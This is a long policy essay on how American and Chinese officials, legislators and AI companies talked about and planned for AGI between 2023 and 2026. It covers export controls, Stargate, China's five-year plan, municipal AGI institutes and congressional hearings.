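The two companies agreed most on electricity, and the White House gave them much of what they wanted there. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government also kept the AI Safety Institute, though in June it had dropped "safety" from the name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

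OpenAI wanted to loosen Biden's framework for chip exports and Anthropic wanted to tighten it, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May. OpenAI made its strongest appeal to the race over copyright, warning that if Chinese developers could use all available data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The White House left copyright out of the plan, although Trump said in a speech the same day that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learned from.

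After the plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of its recommendations "reflect" what Anthropic had proposed. They may, but that does not prove influence. Just Security lists Google, several think tanks, business groups and news publishers among the other respondents, and many of them could have asked for the same things. Republicans also had little need for an AI company to suggest faster permits or lighter regulation. Influence is hard to trace because the consultation's rules let the government reuse submissions without attribution. Better evidence would be officials changing a draft at a company's request, or adopting an unusual proposal that only one company had made. Anthropic made such a proposal, the target of 50 gigawatts by 2027, but the White House did not adopt it.

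### An Action Plan without AGI

The title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins "Winning the Race", and the plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the plan never uses the term AGI, even though OpenAI had offered AGI as a reason to act, and officials describe a race without the endpoint that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

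The *2025 AI Action Plan*, as reproduced by AGORA (2025), says the main obstacle for AI is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of good models. It calls for hospitals, farms, factories and federal agencies to use more AI. Webster's marathoners, who expect AI to spread gradually, would give much the same advice.

Some of the proposals would also make sense to an official who expected AGI. The intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign frontier projects. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is to fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems, because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. But none of these steps requires much sacrifice, and officials justify the DARPA research by saying that soldiers and spies have to rely on these systems, which would be reason enough to fund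 it without AGI.

The policies the administration declined to pursue are more revealing. CSET points out that officials promoted advanced geothermal power, nuclear fission and fusion, and left out solar and wind. If they had expected AGI by 2027, they would have wanted electricity quickly, from any source. New reactors usually take many years, and nobody yet sells electricity from fusion, while a solar farm is among the faster kinds of power plant to build. The plan also doesn't address immigration, although many respondents, including Google, had stressed that American AI depends on foreign talent. At a hearing in September, Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, said the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in grants from the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. Officials may still have believed in AGI, but if so, the belief wasn't strong enough to override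 their positions on renewable energy, immigration or research spending.

### Orders, data centres and exports

Trump's January order can be explained without expectations of AGI. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's rules on AI, and the new administration kept the promise.

On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump signed three more orders. One told federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered ideological bias. Another sped up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for their power lines and other equipment, and opened federal land to builders. Biden's administration had a very different view of AI risk, but he too had ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, a week before he left office.

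The third order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme to export American AI and invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, software and security. Officials had rationed chips to most of the world under Biden's framework, but now they would help companies sell them. The change makes sense if the country whose technology spreads furthest will gain the most, as Huang argued, but less sense if computing power will soon decide which country dominates, because chips in a foreign data centre are not available at home. OpenAI had asked the government both to control exports and to work on "winning diffusion".

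Stargate is the measure most closely connected to AGI, but the government had little part in it. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, planned it with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. They said they would spend $100 billion immediately and the rest over four years. Trump hosted the announcement and promised to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. OpenAI named AGI as its aim in the announcement, but construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun in June 2024, when Biden was president.

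By September 2025 OpenAI was using the first part of the Abilene site, and the partners had named five more American sites. They put the total at nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, though most of that was still only planned. OpenAI has also given the name Stargate to projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain, so the original $500 billion figure is a poor guide to how much has been built.

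OpenAI's submission shows why a company that expects AGI might want to spend so much. OpenAI claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up takes ten times as much as the one before, so if one step costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion. An investor would lose money unless each step were also worth far more than the last. OpenAI said the value of extra intelligence grows faster than exponentially. It gave no evidence for this in the submission, though Stargate's finances depend on something like this being true.

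On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI, in an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Unlike the U.S.-China commission's proposal a year earlier, the order does not mention AGI. It directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use AI to propose hypotheses and run experiments, some in robotic laboratories. Officials had 60 days to choose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the system working on at least one. The mission could succeed with AI that falls well short of AGI. The Manhattan Project comparison suggests that the language of the AGI race was now popular enough to promote other projects.

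### Does the race story serve the people who tell it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors think technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to push for military partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer, whose article draws on their work, quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". It also reports that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published *Situational Awareness*. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the build-up he recommended. He may have invested that way because he believed his own forecast. The critics have backers too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

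The legal scholar Gilad Abiri looks at one use of the story, the claim that a country must give up regulation to win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only on three assumptions:

- a burst of speed produces a lead that lasts
- regulation slows companies down a great deal
- the country is safer overall if it goes faster with fewer safeguards

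He argues against the first by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese models' measured performance fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. OpenAI had also told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", but used this to argue for fewer rules. Abiri's conclusion seems better supported if rivals catch up regardless of the rules. But test scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, and a shortage of chips may leave China further behind than the scores suggest.

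His reply to the second assumption is weaker. He argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but he notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. A carmaker that has to cut emissions may discover a better engine, but it is less clear that an AI company would gain from a safety test that delays a release. In reply to the third, he argues that deregulation would make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and use biological weapons, and would leave governments without the tools to control AGI. This is his most important objection, because it applies even to a country that wins the race.

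Defenders of the race story can reply that the rivalry is real. China has a national plan to lead in AI, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Politicians from both parties took this seriously without mentioning AGI. In *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the September 2025 hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, calls the race "existential to the future of the American economy". The senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, says she does not want China to build the Middle East's data centres. None of the four senators who made opening statements brought up AGI. Ted Budd, who chaired the hearing, compared AI to the internet.

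The rivalry is real, and companies have also exploited it. The race story appeals partly because it can support almost any request. In 2025 Anthropic used it to argue for keeping chips from China, Huang for selling them there, and OpenAI for weaker copyright. Because the story supports opposite policies, it can't have determined which one the government chose, but it may have made some policies harder to defend. After Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", anyone who proposed a new safety rule had to explain why it would not help China. Self-interest also does not easily explain why Altman and Amodei called for slower development in 2026.

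### How a forecast reached Brussels

The best-documented case of an official repeating company forecasts comes from Europe. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the European Union's budget that officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she said.

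Researchers asked the Commission for the evidence behind this claim. It cited its staff's professional knowledge and a review of published material, and the sources it reportedly named included public statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang. In November a group of scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the claim. They argued that scientific evidence did not support the claim and that she had relied on marketing by people with a financial interest in it.

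The scientists had good reason to object to the sources. The three men know a great deal about AI, but two were using such forecasts to raise money and the third was selling the chips. The Commission could have cited independent surveys, which give a wide range of dates. Von der Leyen also presented a disputed forecast as something "we expect", so listeners could easily take it for the Commission's own assessment. It is harder to say that she was wrong, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test.

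It is also unclear whether the forecast changed anything. Von der Leyen was arguing that the EU's next seven-year budget should be flexible enough to deal with surprises, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already given her strong reasons to want that.

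## 2023–2026: what Beijing says and does about AGI

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It is hard to establish whether the Party also wants AGI, partly because the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is ambiguous. *Tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the phrase can describe a chatbot that translates letters and corrects computer code.

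Translators have to choose one meaning, which can make the same policy sound like a bid for human-level machines or like support for a software industry. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this under a post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One objected that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and implied only AI that works across several domains. Another replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than the 2017 document because its priorities usually affect officials' promotions. Both have a point. Officials will take a phrase more seriously in a higher-ranking document, but the document's rank doesn't clarify what the phrase means.

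The English abbreviation is no clearer. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Chinese website called "Way to AGI" that has had more than two million visitors. It mostly teaches people to build simple chatbots and make money from them. Among hundreds of documents, Qian found only two articles about AGI itself. Counting how often people in China mention AGI is therefore a poor way to find out what they expect.

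### From the 2023 Politburo meeting to AI Plus

The Politburo first used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the leaders stressed developing it and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The newsletter's article, from early 2025, stages a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic about whether China is racing to AGI. The Believer argues that the leaders must have meant human-level AI, because people everywhere were discussing it that spring. The Skeptic thinks they may have meant models like ChatGPT.

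Officials' next steps favour the Skeptic. When Chinese leaders announce a major policy, Party media usually clarify it. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in the People's Daily described *tongyong* AI as systems that can do several tasks, unlike specialised AI, which does one, and said it was still at an early stage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made *tongyong* AI a category in a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The *tongyong* AI projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

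In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping chaired the Politburo's second study session on AI. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, noted that the official account of the session did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The Politburo's invited expert, Zheng Nanning, was known for older work on computer vision and pattern recognition. *China’s AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) quotes a state television headline that China would "maintain an application-oriented approach".

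Xi also told the Politburo to master advanced chips and basic software. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute linked this to a growing sense among Chinese leaders that the United States wanted to reach AGI first and use it against China. If he is right, American talk of a race could change Chinese policy even if nobody in the Politburo expected AGI soon, because leaders would only need to believe that the United States expects it and will act accordingly.

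In August 2025, the State Council set targets for AI applications in a plan called AI Plus. It called for smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and similar products to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China was to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Hospitals, shops and offices can contribute to these targets by using existing models, so the targets give local officials little reason to fund AGI research.

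The targets are more modest than the hopes behind them. The State Council (2025) expected AI to help bring about "a revolutionary leap in productive forces", in the newsletter Sinocism's translation. An American executive who expected AGI might say much the same, but in Chinese policy this is also Marxist language for economic growth through technology.

### The five-year plan and the October guidelines

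In March 2026, China's parliament approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, the planners wrote that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The same Chinese term had appeared in the 2017 AI plan, but only in the name of a research topic.

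Here the context points towards AGI in the strong sense. In their next sentence, the planners ask for *tongyong* (general-purpose) large models and industry-specific models to develop side by side. They dealt separately with general-purpose models, which already existed, so when they wrote about exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, they probably meant something that nobody yet knew how to build.

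Even so, "explore" commits the government to very little. Trivium suggests that officials may doubt that making current models larger is the only way to more general AI, or may not want to base national strategy on a contested idea. The planners used much stronger language elsewhere, ordering "extraordinary measures" for decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI isn't on that list, although they named it first among the frontier technologies that need a national research strategy. They also asked officials to study whether to build very large computing clusters.

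Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the central government's tone "remarkably subdued". Beijing kept this tone even though Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 language models ranked highest that month on one widely used index. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter article, finds that much of the plan's wording on AI repeats AI Plus almost exactly. It calls the AGI clause notable but brief, and concludes that Beijing still cares more about near-term uses.

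Officials kept to this course in October 2026. On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on innovation. National Law Review's summary, *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), lists AI Plus, humanoid robots, AI phones, computing power and breakthroughs in basic AI theory, but no goal of reaching AGI. A second set of guidelines, issued on 21 October, groups AI with quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and 6G mobile networks and calls for "diversified technical routes" in all of them, according to National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation”* (2026).

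In the most revealing part of the 9 October guidelines, the leadership warned against bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and said it would hold officials responsible for major losses from blind investment (Reuters, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, 2026). A mayor who could be punished for an empty data centre will avoid the largest and least certain AI projects. Someone who expected AGI within a few years would probably tolerate more waste, as Mark Zuckerberg was willing to do at Meta.

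Beijing is also preparing for AI to replace workers. On 23 October the State Council's General Office issued 18 tasks on AI and employment, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Officials are to assess the risk to jobs when employers adopt AI, watch for early signs of trouble and help people move to new work. Such measures would be needed whether AI ended most office jobs or caused only the much smaller losses that present models can cause.

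### The programmes in Beijing and Wuhan

City governments have been bolder than the central government. In 2020 Beijing's municipal government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). They chose Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead it. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of people, so its founders almost certainly used *tongyong* ("general") to mean human-like general intelligence.

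In May 2023 Beijing's city government announced that it would pool computing power, open up training data and pay for research on large models. It also promised to explore "new paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, including robots and systems modelled on the brain, a promise that national planners repeated in nearly the same words three years later. But the city also wanted to apply the results to medicine, finance, public administration and self-driving cars, so even its AGI programme was partly about getting AI adopted. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and in 2025 Shanghai divided the subject into five subfields.

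*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET report, describes two AI programmes in Wuhan, an industrial city about 700 miles from Beijing. The first began in May 2021, when an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform". Its main model, Zidong Taichu, works with several kinds of data and runs at a municipal computing centre. By September 2024 the centre was serving about 300 companies.

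The second programme, at Peking University's institute in Wuhan with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test policies before introducing them or to monitor the movement of crowds. The researchers also hope that AI will become more general by acting in such an environment and learning from the results, as a child does, instead of by training on ever more text. They build values into the system from the start, partly to keep it in line with the Party's priorities. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, a central government agency, asked for similar simulations in its guide to funding AGI research.

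Wuhan is not trying to match American laboratories in computing power. Its AI computing centre could perform 400 million billion operations a second in 2024. At that speed, it would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. With all the computing capacity projected for the city in 2025, it would take about 39 days if every machine worked on the same model. The Wuhan researchers could still be sincere about AGI, because they are betting on a method that they expect to need less data. But the figures show that neither the city nor the state has backed that bet with the resources it would commit in a national emergency.

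### The case that AGI is central

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, offers the most thorough argument that China is pursuing AGI. He says commentators are wrong to treat frontier research and adoption as alternatives. In his view, research gives the Party general AI that no foreign government can take away, while adoption brings in money and political support. He traces this strategy from the 2017 plan through Xi's two Politburo sessions and the local programmes to AI Plus.

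Johnson is right that a government can do both. But he often finds AGI in texts that don't clearly refer to it. He writes that AI Plus "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but he quotes no passage from it that uses the term. He relies instead on its references to agents and large models, which were already on sale. He treats Xi's April 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although Xi didn't mention AGI. He also cites a speech by Alibaba's chief executive to show what the "Party-state" believes. His evidence is strongest for Beijing's city government, which set up an institute to build AGI.

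Hannas and colleagues go further and call AGI a national goal of China. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* reaches a similar conclusion from hundreds of scientific papers. It reports that many credible Chinese scholars are working on human abilities such as reasoning, common sense and awareness, under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage". The papers show what scientists do, which is harder to stage than a speech. But better reasoning would also improve an ordinary customer-service chatbot, so a state might fund this research without seeking AGI. CSET's researchers do not all agree. Toner saw no special interest in AGI in the Politburo's session.

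### The case that China wants adoption

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke came to the opposite conclusion in The Wire China in 2025, arguing that the race to AGI is among American companies. They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers thought current AI methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and the leadership had not made AGI a national target. After Chinese companies matched Western models in 2024, the government responded by promoting AI adoption more strongly.

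Other writers support this with different evidence. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, cites a report that most delegates to the 2024 session of China's parliament thought AGI was distant and had little to do with the country's economic problems. A year earlier, some had called for an AGI "moonshot". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) looks mainly at companies and finds them competing on efficiency, user numbers, and AI in cars, phones and robots.

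This reading relies heavily on the absence of events such as the announcement of a large project. Their absence is weaker evidence in Beijing than it would be in Washington, because Beijing keeps much of its planning secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also wrote before the five-year plan mentioned AGI, and they were arguing for cooperation with China, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing. CSET has an opposing interest, since it calls for lasting funding to monitor Chinese research in its summary.

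Both sides agree that Beijing wants excellent models and wants people to use them, but they disagree about whether its leaders expect AGI within a few years and would reorganise national policy around it. A government could fund AGI research for decades without believing AGI was close, much as governments have long funded fusion research.

### Budgets, computing power and secrecy

ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It named two developments that would change its mind: the state or major investors pooling resources on a large scale, and a new tone in their public statements. Its funding figures are from early 2025.

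| Source of money | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI "megaproject" | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Bank of China, a state bank | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | The whole AI industry, including chips, data, robots and new materials |
| State chip fund, third round | $47 billion | Domestic chipmaking |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years | Cloud and AI computing equipment |

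These are large sums, but a government that had never heard of AGI could have approved all the state spending. The Skeptic points out that the Bank of China's programme comes to $28 billion a year, against an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate. But Stargate's money comes from companies, and Washington doesn't have an AGI budget either, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two governments differ. It shows that American investors have bet more on AGI than Chinese investors have.

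How China allocates its chips is better evidence of whether its leaders expect AGI soon. By one estimate, the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. Local governments and companies instead spread them over many smaller clusters, and often left them partly idle. Leaders who expected AGI soon could have ordered the owners to give their chips to one or two laboratories. Officials are now studying very large clusters. If they decide to build one and reserve it for a single developer, that would be the clearest sign yet that Beijing has come to expect AGI soon.

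A ban on publishing the strongest Chinese models would be another sign that Beijing expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest, because it would be hard to explain as an adoption policy. Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and adapt them, and the planners want to develop open-source software further. It would be odd to let rivals copy the country's best models if Beijing expected such dominance. But open release also suits a country that is slightly behind, because it wins users and makes the leader's paid products harder to sell. Beijing might therefore end it once Chinese models took the lead or seemed close to AGI.

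Chinese officials' statements conflict. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI and that the technology was a commanding height in great-power rivalry. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science policy, said China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. Ding has far more power over policy, but he may have been trying to reassure foreigners.

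### How a chip shortage could produce the same policy

American export controls make it difficult to infer what Chinese leaders believe about AGI from their AI policies. Suppose one planner in Beijing expects AGI by 2030 and another thinks it is decades away. Neither can buy enough advanced chips to match the largest American training runs. The first would support domestic chipmakers, cheaper ways to train models, and products that earn money for research. The second would support the same things to modernise the economy, so an outsider could not tell from these policies alone which planner had chosen them.

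Many Chinese engineers have also worked around the shortage by designing models that activate only some of their parts for each word, which saves computing. They also store a model's numbers less precisely, and cutting each number from 16 bits to eight halves the memory the model needs. Brookings credits such methods with bringing DeepSeek's V3.2 close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with much less computing power. A model that runs on fewer chips is easier to install in a factory or a phone, so this research also helps adoption.

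The controls can't be the whole explanation, however, because Chinese planners were promoting AI across industry in 2016 and 2017, years before the United States restricted chips. The chip shortage probably strengthened a preference they already had.

After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, Beijing limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers, Brookings reports. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that had proposed an American Manhattan Project, also describes official pressure on Chinese laboratories to use domestic hardware. Officials who thought AGI would arrive in two years and settle the contest with America would have bought every H200 they could get. By accepting slower progress in return for eventual independence, Chinese officials acted as though the competition would last a long time. They may still want AGI, and they may also have feared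 that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese companies depended on it.

### What the companies' leaders say

By the end of 2025, several Chinese company leaders had been as direct about AGI as Sam Altman. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said the company was researching superintelligence and how to control it, and aimed to lead the world.

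Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made a commercial case for AGI. He said it would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do and, because wages make up half of the world's economic output, would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba rents out computing power, so, like Nvidia in the United States, it gains when customers believe such predictions. Liang had less to gain from making them, since in early 2025 DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress and depended on its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer.

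Others disagree. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Brookings found in 2026 that Chinese developers discuss AGI as a turning point in history less often than American developers do, and named Liang and Wu as exceptions.

The state has honoured these companies without adopting their goal of AGI. Within weeks of R1's success, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The meeting with Li reportedly concerned the annual work report, in which the government later promised wide use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. At the meeting with Xi, hardware makers such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD had the most prestigious seats. In 2023, regulators had made Baidu wait months to open its chatbot to the public while they finished new rules for such services.

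In 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and both were good enough to reopen the argument. An article in The Wire China called the releases a "shock" to anyone who thought Chinese laboratories had stopped trying to build frontier models. It blamed that belief on analysts who saw Beijing promoting AI for economic growth and concluded that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming.

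The models show that Chinese laboratories care about more than applications. They are much weaker evidence about the government, because a company can pursue AGI in a country whose leaders mainly want better factories. The October 2026 guidelines, issued after both releases, still promoted AI Plus. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had described a similar pattern after the successes of 2024.

It is also unclear how much strong Chinese models owe to independent research. American companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's better one. USCC lists Moonshot and Z.ai among the accused. A laboratory that depended on distillation would find it easier to stay close behind the leader than to overtake it. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of the companies' success, since they also publish innovations that American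 AI leaders recognise as genuine.

### Human control and global cooperation

The Politburo called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI as early as 2018, and the leadership used the same words in October 2026. In April 2025 Xi went further, warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calling for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of danger and respond to emergencies. Both the five-year plan and the October guidelines repeat this call. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that this amounts to admitting transformative AI is possible, because nobody who thought it impossible would fear that it might threaten humanity.

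But Xi did not say which risks he meant, and a call for "controllable" AI could appeal both to censors and to researchers who fear losing control of AI systems. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, noted that Chinese rules so far deal mostly with political content, privacy and bias. But they added that security experts and the bodies that write technical standards increasingly discuss extreme dangers, so the Politburo may have discussed them too.

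In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" is often part of the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which DigiChina's editor explains as freedom from troublesome dependence on foreigners. The founders of Wuhan's platform promised AGI that was *zizhu kekong*. CSET translates this as "autonomously controllable AGI", which could suggest a machine that obeys its operators, but the founders more likely meant AGI that runs on Chinese chips and software.

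Beijing presents AI abroad as something to share. Xi told the Politburo that AI could be a "global public good" and that China should help poorer countries use it. In February 2025, Chinese experts, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. That July in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that included common technical standards. The five-year plan supports a framework open to all countries.

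These offers also serve Chinese interests. Countries that build on Chinese models are more likely to buy Chinese cloud services and support China's proposals on standards, and Toner expected Beijing to emphasize the theme more as the United States withdrew from international leadership. But China has had few chances to show how far it would cooperate. The international network of safety institutes excluded Chinese institutions, and the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. An agreement to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would test Beijing's intentions much better than another declaration, because it would require China to give something up.

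## June 2025–April 2026: Congress, the sceptics and chip sales to China

American politicians were often more certain of Beijing's intentions than the evidence justified. On 25 June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, told a hearing that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". The official account of a Politburo study session on AI two months earlier did not mention AGI. Views in Washington also differed. Within six months Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, the president's AI adviser had said that predictions of its sudden arrival were wrong, and Trump had agreed to let China buy much better chips.

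### The House hearing on AI and China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) lists 16 members as present, four of whom mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name. Neal Dunn, a Republican, only asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world". The other three, all Democrats, expressed more definite views.

Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which people fight machines that have escaped their control, and said he was drafting an AGI Safety Act. It would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Ritchie Torres wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first, because he thought the country that did so would probably be the superpower of the century. He called for "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and his main practical request was to keep tax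 credits for clean energy. Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether the whole world would then face an AI that nobody controlled.

The witnesses disagreed too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, repeated the company's forecast that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for stronger chip controls, federal testing of models and faster adoption by government agencies. When Ro Khanna, a Democrat, suggested compulsory outside checks for high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early to decide because there were no agreed tests yet. He wanted them ready within a year.

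Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted to win through deregulation, exports and tighter protection of American technology. The second, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time". To address it, he proposed a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He thus applied the dominance doctrine to AI in general and the extinction doctrine to superintelligence.

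The two are hard to separate in practice. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked Beall which red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. He did not say that Americans could cross that line safely. Moran agreed with him, then repeated that "we have to win this race".

Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, said it was difficult or impossible to predict how AI would develop. He worried that Chinese commanders might trust it too much and start a war they could not win. He also suspected that nobody in China was discussing the risks in a similar way. He was mistaken about that, since Xi had spoken publicly of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges" in April.

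The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, didn't mention AGI. He called AI the centre of a new Cold War and asked for "airtight export controls", citing smuggling, stolen technology and military use. He had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced chips to verify their location.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treated the hearing as a turning point, saying members asked questions that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The questions were better informed than a call to beat China, but two of the three witnesses worked for organisations concerned with very advanced AI, so members' interest in it isn't surprising. Transformer also pointed out that Congress seemed ready to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban six days later, though many opponents wanted to protect child-safety laws and states' rights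 rather than prepare for AGI.

### How many members of Congress expect AGI?

In January 2026 an independent analyst tried to measure the AI views of every member of Congress. The analyst used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the results on belief in AGI, concern that AI endangers humanity, and focus on competition with China. The analyst then compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

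Only about 20 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. The published list of 21 consists of ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Belief in AGI did not follow party lines, but the members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats. Both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

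The individual scores are much less reliable than the broad pattern, because the study includes some people who may not believe in AGI and misses at least one who apparently does. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is on the list for saying that winning in AI matters as much as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. Eric Burlison is there for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies. Someone who thought AGI was impossible could say either thing. Torres isn't listed, although he had told the June hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably dominate the century.

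The China scale has a different problem. Members scored 100 if China was their only reason for caring about AI and 50 if it was one of several, so a member who had made one remark about China could score higher than one who had spent years on chip controls and also cared about jobs. The analyst checked many quotations and found few errors, but the scores can be wrong even when the quotations are accurate. A search of public statements also can't find what members said in classified briefings.

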